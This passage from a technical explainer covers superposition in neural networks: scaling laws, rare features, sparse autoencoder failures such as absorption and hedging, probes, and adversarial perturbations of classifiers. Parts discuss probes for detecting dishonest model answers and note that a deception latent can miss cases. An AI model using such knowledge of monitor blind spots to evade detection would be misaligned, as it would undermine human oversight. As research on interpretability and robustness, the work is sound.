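Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four families of real models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and the token's row of weights in the output layer as the feature's direction. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final activation vector with that token's row.

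All the rows had nonzero lengths even though there are far more tokens than dimensions, so the researchers concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared cosine similarity between rows fell roughly as 1/m, with a lot of scatter. Token frequencies in four text collections had an exponent α close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts a 1/m law.

Language models minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token, rather than squared error. Liu and colleagues argue that this loss should still depend on squared overlaps. They consider a final activation vector that points along the correct token's row and expand the loss for small overlaps with other rows. The terms proportional to the overlaps reflect which words can replace one another in a sentence, which depends on the language and not on the width. The squared terms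 shrink as 1/m.

They then fitted the measured losses with the formula

loss = C/m^a + a constant,

using the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The constants are necessary because even a perfect model cannot know every next word. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the part of the loss that depends on width. From published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

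These values are evidence against weak superposition of tokens. In the example with 128,000 features and α = 1, doubling the width of a network that drops the rarest features reduces the loss by only 20 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3.

### Objections

Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the output layer and uses tokens in place of features. Hidden layers could be in a different regime. In the output layer, only one token is correct at each position, so k is 1 and k ln(d/k) is about 12 for 128,000 tokens, far below any realistic width. For a hidden layer, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest up to 300 active features out of as many as 34 million, which gives about 3,500, similar to the widths of real models. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it can't show whether such a layer represents all its features or drops the rarest.

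A nonzero row is also weak evidence that a model represents a token. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found 478 unused tokens in the language model MiniCPM5 that have the same output row, with a length of 0.385. The rows are far from zero but cannot distinguish the tokens from one another.

The length of a row doesn't reliably reflect frequency either. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, frequent features tended to have the longest directions. In those of Guo and colleagues, they had slightly shorter directions than other represented features, because they received less interference and needed less filtering. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that early in the training of the language model OLMo-1B, the lengths of output rows rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*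 reports a correlation of only 0.03 between row length and frequency in the much larger Qwen3.8-27B.

Random rows would also show the 1/m pattern in the overlaps, so the pattern is not very informative. Other mechanisms can produce a loss exponent near 1. Weak superposition does so if the features that matter are concepts rather than tokens, and the concepts' frequencies fall with α ≈ 1.9. Liu and colleagues also mention an earlier model in which many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors. Averaging these errors makes the loss fall as 1/m without interference between features. A stronger test would change the overlaps or the feature frequencies directly and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

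Depth is a further complication, because wider models usually have more layers as well. The fitted exponent of 0.91 therefore combines the effects of both. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate them with the formula

loss = A/D^(1/3) + B/m + C/L + a constant,

where D is the amount of training data and L is the number of layers. They argue that feature frequencies change the coefficients but not the exponents. The formula fits losses from Pythia and Chinchilla well, but the Pythia estimates for width and depth rest on only six models and three fitted coefficients. Liu and Gore themselves call this evidence less conclusive than that for training time.

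According to this formula, when a model makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1. Doubling the width alone would then remove only a sixth of the loss above the constant. If the number of parameters is also fixed, a wider model must have fewer layers. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), which compared models with about a million parameters each, one with 5 layers of width 128 had a loss of 1.56, compared with 1.66 for 2 layers of width 196 and 1.71 for 24 layers of width 56.

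### Facts that are rare in the training data

Frequency also matters for what hidden layers represent. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 kinds of facts, such as countries' capitals and the instruments musicians play, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, three models whose training data are public.

For each kind of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, a linear map approximates the model's computation from the subject's activation vector, such as that of "Miles Davis", to the final activation vector, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The map was tested by using it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would give a different answer, such as "guitar". A high success rate means one linear map describes how the model recalls that kind of fact.

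The success rate correlated more strongly with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the answers alone (0.59). Average success was above 90 percent once the pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could also use such scores, along with the model's own probabilities, to estimate how often an answer occurred in the training data to within a factor of ten in about 70 percent of cases.

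In the OLMo models, the thresholds were the same early and late in training, so the number of appearances so far mattered, not their share of the text. In the toy models, only the share matters, because they train on new samples until the loss stops falling. A language model may therefore lack a linear representation of a rare fact because it has seen too few examples, even if the layer has room for it. This is unlikely for whole tokens, because even the token at rank 100,000 from the earlier example would occur about 1.6 million times in 2 trillion tokens of training text.

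The stars and constellations in the study appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. Given a few examples in the prompt, the model still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but edits with the linear map succeeded in only 44 percent of cases. Merullo and colleagues do not know how the model recalls the constellations for which the edits fail. They also did not change the training data, so they cannot rule out that rare kinds of facts are harder to represent linearly for reasons other than their rarity.

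## Rare variants of a common concept: why they are hard to detect

A rare variant of a common concept is harder to detect than an unrelated concept that is equally rare. The variant's direction lies close to that of the common concept, which is active far more often, so a readout for the variant mostly responds to the common concept.

### A detection example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a language model reads medical notes and has one feature for "bacterial pneumonia", which is common, and another for "fungal pneumonia", which is rare. The two features' directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. The layer has a width of 4,096, and each note also activates 100 unrelated features with value 1 along random directions. These add noise with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.156 to any readout along a direction of length 1. A million notes mention bacterial pneumonia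 and 1,000 mention fungal pneumonia, and the corresponding feature always activates with value 1.

The simplest readout is the dot product of the activation with the rare direction. It averages 1 for rare notes and 0.8 for common ones, so 0.9 is a natural threshold. A rare note falls below this threshold if its noise is under −0.1, which is 0.64 standard deviations below the mean. This happens 26 percent of the time, so the readout detects about 740 of the 1,000 rare notes. But 26 percent of the common notes also cross the threshold, because their noise is above 0.1. That makes 261,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 350 is correct. A threshold of 1.4 would reduce the false alarms to about 60, but it would detect only about five rare notes.

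A better readout uses only the part of the rare direction that is orthogonal to the common direction. The rare direction is the sum of 0.8 times the common direction and this orthogonal part, whose length is 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With the orthogonal part scaled to length 1, the readout averages 0 for common notes and 0.6 for rare ones, and the noise stays the same. A threshold of 0.6 detects the half of the rare notes whose noise is positive. A common note crosses it only if its noise is more than 3.84 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about six times in 100,000.

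| Readout | Average for rare notes | Average for common notes | Threshold | Rare notes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the rare direction | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | about 740 | about 261,000 |
| Along its orthogonal part | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | about 500 | about 60 |

The result depends strongly on the overlap. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the orthogonal part has a length of only 0.31, and the second readout would find about 33 rare notes for the same 60 false alarms. A wider layer helps because it reduces the noise. At a width of 8,192 and the original similarity of 0.8, the second readout could find about 940 rare notes with 60 false alarms.

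### Why the better readout needs rare examples

The million common notes determine the common direction almost exactly, but they contain no information about where the orthogonal part lies in the other 4,095 dimensions. Only rare notes contain that information, and each one is very noisy. The 100 unrelated features in a note have nearly orthogonal directions of length 1, so their sum has length about 10, compared with 0.6 for the orthogonal part.

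A simple estimate takes the average activation vector of n labeled rare notes, subtracts the average of the common notes, and removes whatever still points along the common direction. This leaves the orthogonal part plus noise of length about 10/√n. If we scale the estimate to length 1 and use it as the readout, the average for new rare notes is

0.36 / √(0.36 + 100/n).

The threshold stays at 0.6, so there are still about 60 false alarms per million common notes.

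| Labeled rare notes | Average readout for new rare notes | Found out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0.31 | about 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | about 330 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | about 480 |

In this example, the layer contains enough information to find half of the rare notes, but a researcher with 100 labeled examples would find only about 3 percent of them.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

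Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but their training objective only weakly favors learning rare variants. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for the common version of a concept but none for the rare one. In a note with the rare variant, it reconstructs the concept as 0.8 times the common direction, and the missing part adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the squared error. Over 1,000 such notes, the total is 360. A latent for an unrelated feature that also occurs 1,000 times would remove an error of 1,000. Leaving the sparsity penalty aside, a latent for the rare variant therefore reduces the error only as much as one for an unrelated feature that occurs 360 times.

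Templeton and colleagues used their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet to measure how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary contains it. They gave the model a prompt containing a concept and took the five most active latents at the last token. A language model described what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any description was specific to the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary, which has 34 million latents.

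They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In every category, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones did not, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million latents in use, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

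The dictionaries' training text closely resembled the model's own, so the test cannot show whether this relationship depends on a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' text or in the model's. The researchers counted a concept by searching for its name, which inflates the count for an element such as lead, whose name has other meanings. A concept without its own latent may also be represented by a combination of latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

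Tests with known features avoid some of these problems. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent features. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered slightly more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents from image models to labeled attributes in a collection of bird photographs. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the four retrieved images showed a bird with that coloring. The paper attributes such failures to the rarity of the concept and to errors in the labels.

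### Splitting: one latent becomes several

In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace a broad one. This is called feature splitting, and it can give a rare variant its own latent. For example, the smallest of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven.

Splitting can also divide a concept along lines of little interest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B using a task with known answers, identifying a token's first letter. One dictionary had separate latents for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". To detect such splits, the researchers trained probes on one latent, then two, and so on. They counted a split when an additional latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision, the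 share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Splitting a feature into more latents can lower the loss even when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the data came from only two features, with random variation around each. For a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

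### Absorption: the general latent misses specific cases

In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general latent should cover. In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word was active instead.

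The sparsity penalty makes rare variants of a common concept hard to detect. Let the orthogonal unit vectors w_1 and w_2 be the directions for "starts with S" and the word "short". The token "short" has both features, so its activation is h = w_1 + w_2.

| | Latents active on "short" | Their directions | Penalty, before weighting by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | Both | w_1 and w_2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
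| Absorption | Only the "short" latent | w_1 + w_2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct h exactly, but the second has a lower penalty. The general latent's encoder uses the weights w_1 − w_2, so the latent doesn't activate on "short", where (w_1 − w_2) · (w_1 + w_2) = 0. Its activation is still 1 on every other word that starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. But when one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

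The researchers also tested whether Gemma used the absorbed information. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting this latent to zero sharply lowered the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. When they first removed the part of the latent's direction along the probe's, setting it to zero no longer had this effect.

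One measure of how common absorption is counts the tokens that a probe classified correctly but the general latents missed, and on which one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. The average rate reached about 35% of the tokens the probe classified correctly, and it was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. This is probably an underestimate, because the measure leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent is only weakly active. Shi and colleagues caution that the measure relies on three hand-chosen thresholds and has no estimated false positive rate. It also covers only the first-letter task, and it stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

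Absorption makes a general latent an unreliable detector of its concept. The inputs that most strongly activate the "starts with S" latent all fit its label, so examining them doesn't show that the latent fails to activate on "short". A latent for deception might likewise miss a particular kind of deception that has its own latent in the dictionary.

### Hedging: one latent mixes several features

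Small dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, *Feature Hedging*, 2025). If a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, a latent for one also includes part of the other.

The simplest example is an autoencoder with one latent and two orthogonal features. The first feature is active on 25 percent of inputs, and the second is active on a fifth of those and never on its own. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first feature, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. But for a latent without biases, the first principal component, which combines the first feature with 0.24 times the second, reduces the error to 0.038. In the trained autoencoder, the latent's cosine similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of that with the first, close to the calculated 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty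 doesn't help, because including the second feature never makes the latent active on more inputs.

The amount of the second feature in the mixture depends on how common that feature is. If it accompanied the first on only one input in 1,000, the best direction would include about 0.001 times the second feature. Hedging therefore contaminates latents with moderately common variants but adds almost nothing from very rare ones.

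If two features tend to exclude each other, as different versions of a concept often do, the latent for the first includes a negative component of the second, so it responds less when both are present.

In language models, the true features are unknown, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training it, and also continued training the original on the same text. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move along the new one's by more than chance would predict. In Gemma 2 2B, they found hedging at every dictionary size they tried, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it was much stronger at 4,096 and below. In one case they added a single latent, which responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new one's direction was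 one for "rel", an attribute used mainly in such links.

Not every test finds merged features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 dictionaries trained on data with 256 known features. None recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the criterion for merging two features. Splitting occurred in 5 of the 20 runs with 512 latents, the largest size tested. Reconstruction was nearly as good as possible, but fewer than 4 percent of the features had a matching latent, and about ten times too many latents were active. A dictionary can therefore miss most features without showing any of the three problems described above.

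### Larger and differently trained dictionaries

Making a dictionary larger helps with rare concepts and hedging, but it increases absorption. Shi and colleagues summarize a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries across seven designs. Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every design, but worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka.

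*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced this design. The first group of latents must rebuild the activation vector alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. The loss therefore penalizes a general latent in the first group for staying inactive on "short", even if a specific latent in a later group represents it, because the first group alone would rebuild "short" badly. However, the first group is itself a small dictionary, so it suffers from hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso reduced this problem by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. With each group weighted about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one, the dictionaries outperformed both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries on several tests, but neither problem disappeared.

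Other changes are meant to keep latents from going unused. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compared several, such as restarting inactive latents, on data with known features. These changes substantially improved feature recovery, but the paper's own method, BeFOND, scored highest, including on rare features.

### Dictionaries for one domain

Researchers can change the text a dictionary learns from instead of enlarging the dictionary. Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, but only in a domain that makes up a thousandth of all text. Within that domain, it occurs once in a million tokens. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds there too, a dictionary trained only on that domain would need about a million latents in use instead of a billion.

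Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, were among the first to try this. They started with a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B. They searched a large web collection for text similar to a physics sample of about 9,200 tokens, selected 13.9 million tokens, and continued training the dictionary on these. Its latents then covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than those of a dictionary that had continued training on the whole collection.

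They also tried a loss that emphasizes badly rebuilt inputs:

tilted loss = (1/t) ln(the average of e^(t × loss) over a batch).

A larger t gives more weight to the highest losses. For example, suppose 999 inputs in a batch have a loss of 0.1 and one rare input has a loss of 1. Ordinary training gives each input a thousandth of the total weight, while training with t = 10 gives the rare input 89 percent. Muhamed and colleagues report that this weighting improved the detection of rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones.

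Their best-known result is a 12.5 percent increase in accuracy on the worst-performing group in a test with short biographies. A classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses relied partly on gender to tell the two professions apart. Removing gender-related latents corrected this more effectively with the specialized dictionaries than with the general ones. This shows that specialized dictionaries can be useful, but it doesn't show that they detect rare variants, because gender is not a rare concept and the researchers used labeled data to decide which latents to remove.

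O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical text, nearly all of it exam questions. For two Gemma 2 models, these explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than general dictionaries of the same size from Gemma Scope. The medical dictionaries included a latent for infectious mononucleosis. Less of their reconstruction error could be predicted linearly from the activation vector, which suggests that they missed fewer linear features.

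These results are promising but indirect. The comparison used text from the domain that only the new dictionaries were trained on. Variance explained is also a weak measure of whether a dictionary contains the right features, since even largely random directions score well on it. A test like the London boroughs one, but with rare diseases, would be more informative.

Restricting the domain also helps less with rare variants than with rare concepts in general. Bacterial and fungal pneumonia are both more frequent in medical text than in ordinary text, so fungal pneumonia is more likely to get a latent. But there may still be 1,000 bacterial cases for every fungal one, and the false alarms in the detection example depend on that ratio.

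### Probes with few or unbalanced examples

When the rare concept is known in advance, researchers can instead train a supervised probe on labeled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on activation vectors with probes on sparse autoencoder latents, using 113 classification tasks and Gemma 2 9B. They expected latents to help most when data were scarce or unbalanced, since a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should need fewer examples.

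For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then chose again with probes on dictionary latents added to the five. They compared the two choices on new data, varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, in a separate test, the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. Adding the probes on latents gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. These probes did best on up to 40 of the 113 tasks, but not consistently enough to be worth including.

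This fits the detection example. A probe on activation vectors can use any direction, including the part of the rare direction that is orthogonal to the common one. If a dictionary doesn't reconstruct that part, a probe on its latents may have no signal for detecting the rare variant. However, even 5 percent positive examples is 50 times the share of rare notes in the illustration.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied a more extreme imbalance in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples and either the same number of negative examples or many more. The two tasks were detecting spam using Gemma 2 9B, with up to 1,750 negative examples, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with up to 340. The researchers tested several kinds of probe, including one based on the 1,024 latents that differed most between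 the two classes.

The table shows how much the five best probes gained from using all the negative examples. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Recall is the share of positive examples found when the threshold allows false alarms on 1 percent of negative ones.

| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
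| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

The gains did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages, where the spam probes had slightly lower recall with the extra negative examples. Adding spam generated by a language model also helped, by about as much as doubling the number of real examples. But ten or twenty times as many examples usually made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated text.

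Spam is easier to detect than the rare notes in the illustration. It affects a whole email, and some of the probes averaged activation vectors over all the tokens, which reduces noise from unrelated features. The negative examples were also ordinary emails, rather than examples of a common version of the same concept whose direction overlaps with that of spam.

The measures also make detecting rare variants look easier than it is, because the test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In the pneumonia example, the readout along the orthogonal part has an AUC of 0.997. If it gave false alarms on 1 percent of the million common notes, it would find about 930 of the 1,000 rare ones but also produce 10,000 false alarms, more than ten for every rare note found. A useful test for rare variants has to measure the number of false alarms at the frequencies expected in practice.

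Probes also require someone to know what to look for, so *Position* (2025) recommends dictionaries for discovering unknown concepts. If a dictionary reveals a variant, a probe trained on examples of it can then detect it more reliably. Combining the two doesn't help with variants too rare for the dictionary to learn.

### Telling the failures apart

If no latent responds to fungal pneumonia, the model may not represent it at all, or may represent it in a way that the readout can't separate from bacterial pneumonia. Or the dictionary may have failed to learn it even though the information is easy to read. Probes and the dictionary's reconstruction error can help distinguish these cases.

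| Failure | Probe on the activation vector h | What the dictionary shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the feature | Fails even with many examples and flexible readouts | No latent responds to the feature |
| The readout can't separate it | The simple readout fails but a better one succeeds | A matching latent may exist but stay silent or respond to the common version |
| The dictionary never learned it | Succeeds | A probe succeeds on the error h − h′ but fails on the rebuilt vector h′ |

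The last row follows from the detection example. If a dictionary has a latent only for the common version, its reconstruction of a rare note's activation leaves out the orthogonal part. That part remains in the reconstruction error, where a probe trained on enough examples can find it.

The easiest way to check whether a model knows a concept is to ask it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, so it knew even those for which the dictionary had no latent. But the information might be in another layer, or appear only when the model needs it. A probe can test whether it is present at a particular layer and token. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess-playing models in which probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts. The dictionaries also did worst on those six, so part of the problem may lie in the model.

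A failed probe doesn't prove that the feature is absent. With 100 labeled examples, the probe in the illustration finds almost nothing, although the model represents the rare version clearly. Researchers can check whether the probe is still improving as they add examples, and try other layers and nonlinear probes. A successful probe can also mislead. In the chess study, probes scored 0.89 even on an untrained model when detecting whether castling was still allowed, because the answer depends partly on how many moves the players have made. Running the same test on an untrained model is a useful control. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers also have to change the feature and see whether the output changes, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

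A latent can also have the right direction for a feature but never activate when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained sparse autoencoders on a toy model with known features. In a good dictionary, 22 features had a latent whose direction matched with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, ignoring the sign. For two of the 22, the matching latent was never active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained dictionary, this was true for 17 of 22. One cause is antipodal pairs, which are features that point in opposite directions. A latent for one feature also matches its opposite if the sign is ignored, but its ReLU outputs zero when the opposite feature is active.

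Even a dictionary with exactly the right directions can give wrong values, because features that point in opposite directions cancel when both are active. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which two such features with values of 1.0 and 0.8 are read as 0.2 and 0. They prove that these errors disappear only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost no two features are active together. The errors come from the readout, so a larger dictionary with the same kind of readout wouldn't fix them.

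*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only learns to reconstruct activation vectors can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Probes can also confuse features that occur together. If every labeled note about fungal pneumonia also mentions a transplant, a probe may learn to detect transplants, much as a probe for "Beatles" may detect the words that usually appear with it. Testing the probe requires notes about fungal pneumonia without a transplant, and notes about transplant patients who have bacterial pneumonia.

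## Image classifiers: small perturbations that add up interference

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a network gets it wrong. For example, a network may label a photo of a truck as a car after a change too small for a person to see. Researchers have found adversarial examples for almost every kind of network. They disagree about the cause, but interference between features is one candidate.

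On ordinary inputs, few features are active together, and their contributions to a readout partly cancel. An attacker can choose an input on which the contributions all have the same sign.

### How small overlaps add up

In the 2022 toy model, the readout of feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, is the sum of (w_i · w_j) f_j over all features j. If an attacker changes each value f_j by a small amount δ_j, the readout changes by

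(w_i · w_1) δ_1 + (w_i · w_2) δ_2 + … + (w_i · w_d) δ_d.

Suppose the vector of changes δ has length at most η. The sum is largest when each δ_j is proportional to the overlap w_i · w_j, because then no product is negative. If the feature directions have length 1, the largest possible change in the readout is η/√C_i, where C_i is the feature's capacity. A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, so an attacker can move its readout by at most η.

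For example, in a layer of width 100 with 10,000 features along random directions, a typical overlap is 0.1 and a typical capacity is about 0.01. An input with four active features of value 1 has length 2. It typically causes interference of 0.2 in the readout of an absent feature, which a bias of −0.5 nearly always removes. The table shows how a perturbation of length 0.1, or 5 percent of the input's length, can change that readout.

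| Perturbation | Typical change in each other feature | Change in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 | About 0.01 |
| Chosen, if no directions overlapped | 0 | 0.1 |
| Chosen, with random directions | 0.001 | 1.0 |

The chosen perturbation moves the readout as far as the feature would if it were present. About half of the changes make absent features slightly negative, which never happens in ordinary data, but an attacker who could only increase values would still move the readout by about 0.7. Effective interference, the measure Costa and Tolooshams applied to Pythia-160M, averages over ordinary data, so it would miss such combinations.

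Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy model with perturbations up to a tenth of the average input length. They used the weights to calculate the best attack on each output, then applied the most damaging one. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Small changes can also add up without superposition. A color photo of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If a readout adds them with weights of 1 and −1, changing each number by 2/255 in the right direction moves the result by 24, while random changes of that size typically move it by 0.4. The existence of adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence for superposition. A better test is whether the overlaps between features predict which perturbations work.

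### A classifier with more classes than dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a small classifier. Each input contains one or more numbers per class, which count as evidence for that class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

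The network computes h = Ex from the input x, then gives each class c the score w_c · h. It has d classes and a smaller width m, so the class directions must overlap. To make it answer b instead of a, an attacker has to raise the score of b relative to that of a. A perturbation δ of the input changes this difference by

(w_b − w_a) · Eδ = δ · Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

For a fixed length of δ, the most damaging perturbation points along Eᵀ(w_b − w_a), the difference between the two class directions mapped back to the input space, because a dot product is largest when the two vectors are parallel. In the trained networks, each input number had nearly the same direction as its class, so the attack changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to w_c · (w_b − w_a).

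If all class directions are orthogonal, this is zero for every class except a and b. Otherwise the attacker can also use the evidence for other classes. The table shows an example using three class directions from Stevinson and colleagues, with invented input values. The perturbation has length 0.1 and is meant to change the answer from B to A.

| Class | Direction | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
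|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| C | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

B still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs A. The largest change is to the evidence for C, which is neither the correct class nor the attacker's target. With three orthogonal directions, no perturbation of this length could have changed the output. If C had the direction (0.71, 0.71), equally close to A and B, the best attack from B to A would not change the evidence for C. The attack therefore depends on both the number of directions and their arrangement.

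### Testing the small classifier

The usual way to find adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the loss and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance. The cosine similarity between the perturbations it found and the calculated ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random perturbations, it was 0.

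This agreement is to be expected. In a linear network, the gradient of the loss is a combination of differences between class directions, translated back through E, so a gradient method should find something close to the calculated attack. Two methods that use only the network's outputs provide a more independent check. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, their perturbations had cosine similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 with the calculated ones.

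Stevinson and colleagues also studied why an attack designed for one network often works on another. They trained networks from different random starting points and varied which inputs tended to be active together. When all inputs were independent, the class directions differed from run to run, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When inputs were active in pairs, 33 percent transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbors tended to be active together, the class directions had nearly the same arrangement in every run, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

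If one network's directions are an exact rotation of another's, the two networks compute the same scores, so every attack on one transfers to the other. The experiment shows that correlations in the data can bring independently trained networks close to such a rotation.

When the width equaled the number of classes, the network learned orthogonal class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The researchers also kept the width fixed and added classes. The table shows the share of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack.

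| Width | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes may also narrow the gap between the two largest totals, which would make attacks easier even without overlap. In another control that avoids this problem, the researchers forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

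### Photographs

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. These models process an image as a sequence of small patches. The researchers inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores and limited attacks to changes of at most 2 in each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

For each successful attack from class a to class b, they compared the predicted and estimated effects on the scores of the other eight classes. The predicted effect on class c is w_c · (w_b − w_a), and the estimate of how strongly the perturbation pushed that class's score comes from the score's gradient. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps.

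| Width | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy on blurred or noisy photos | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

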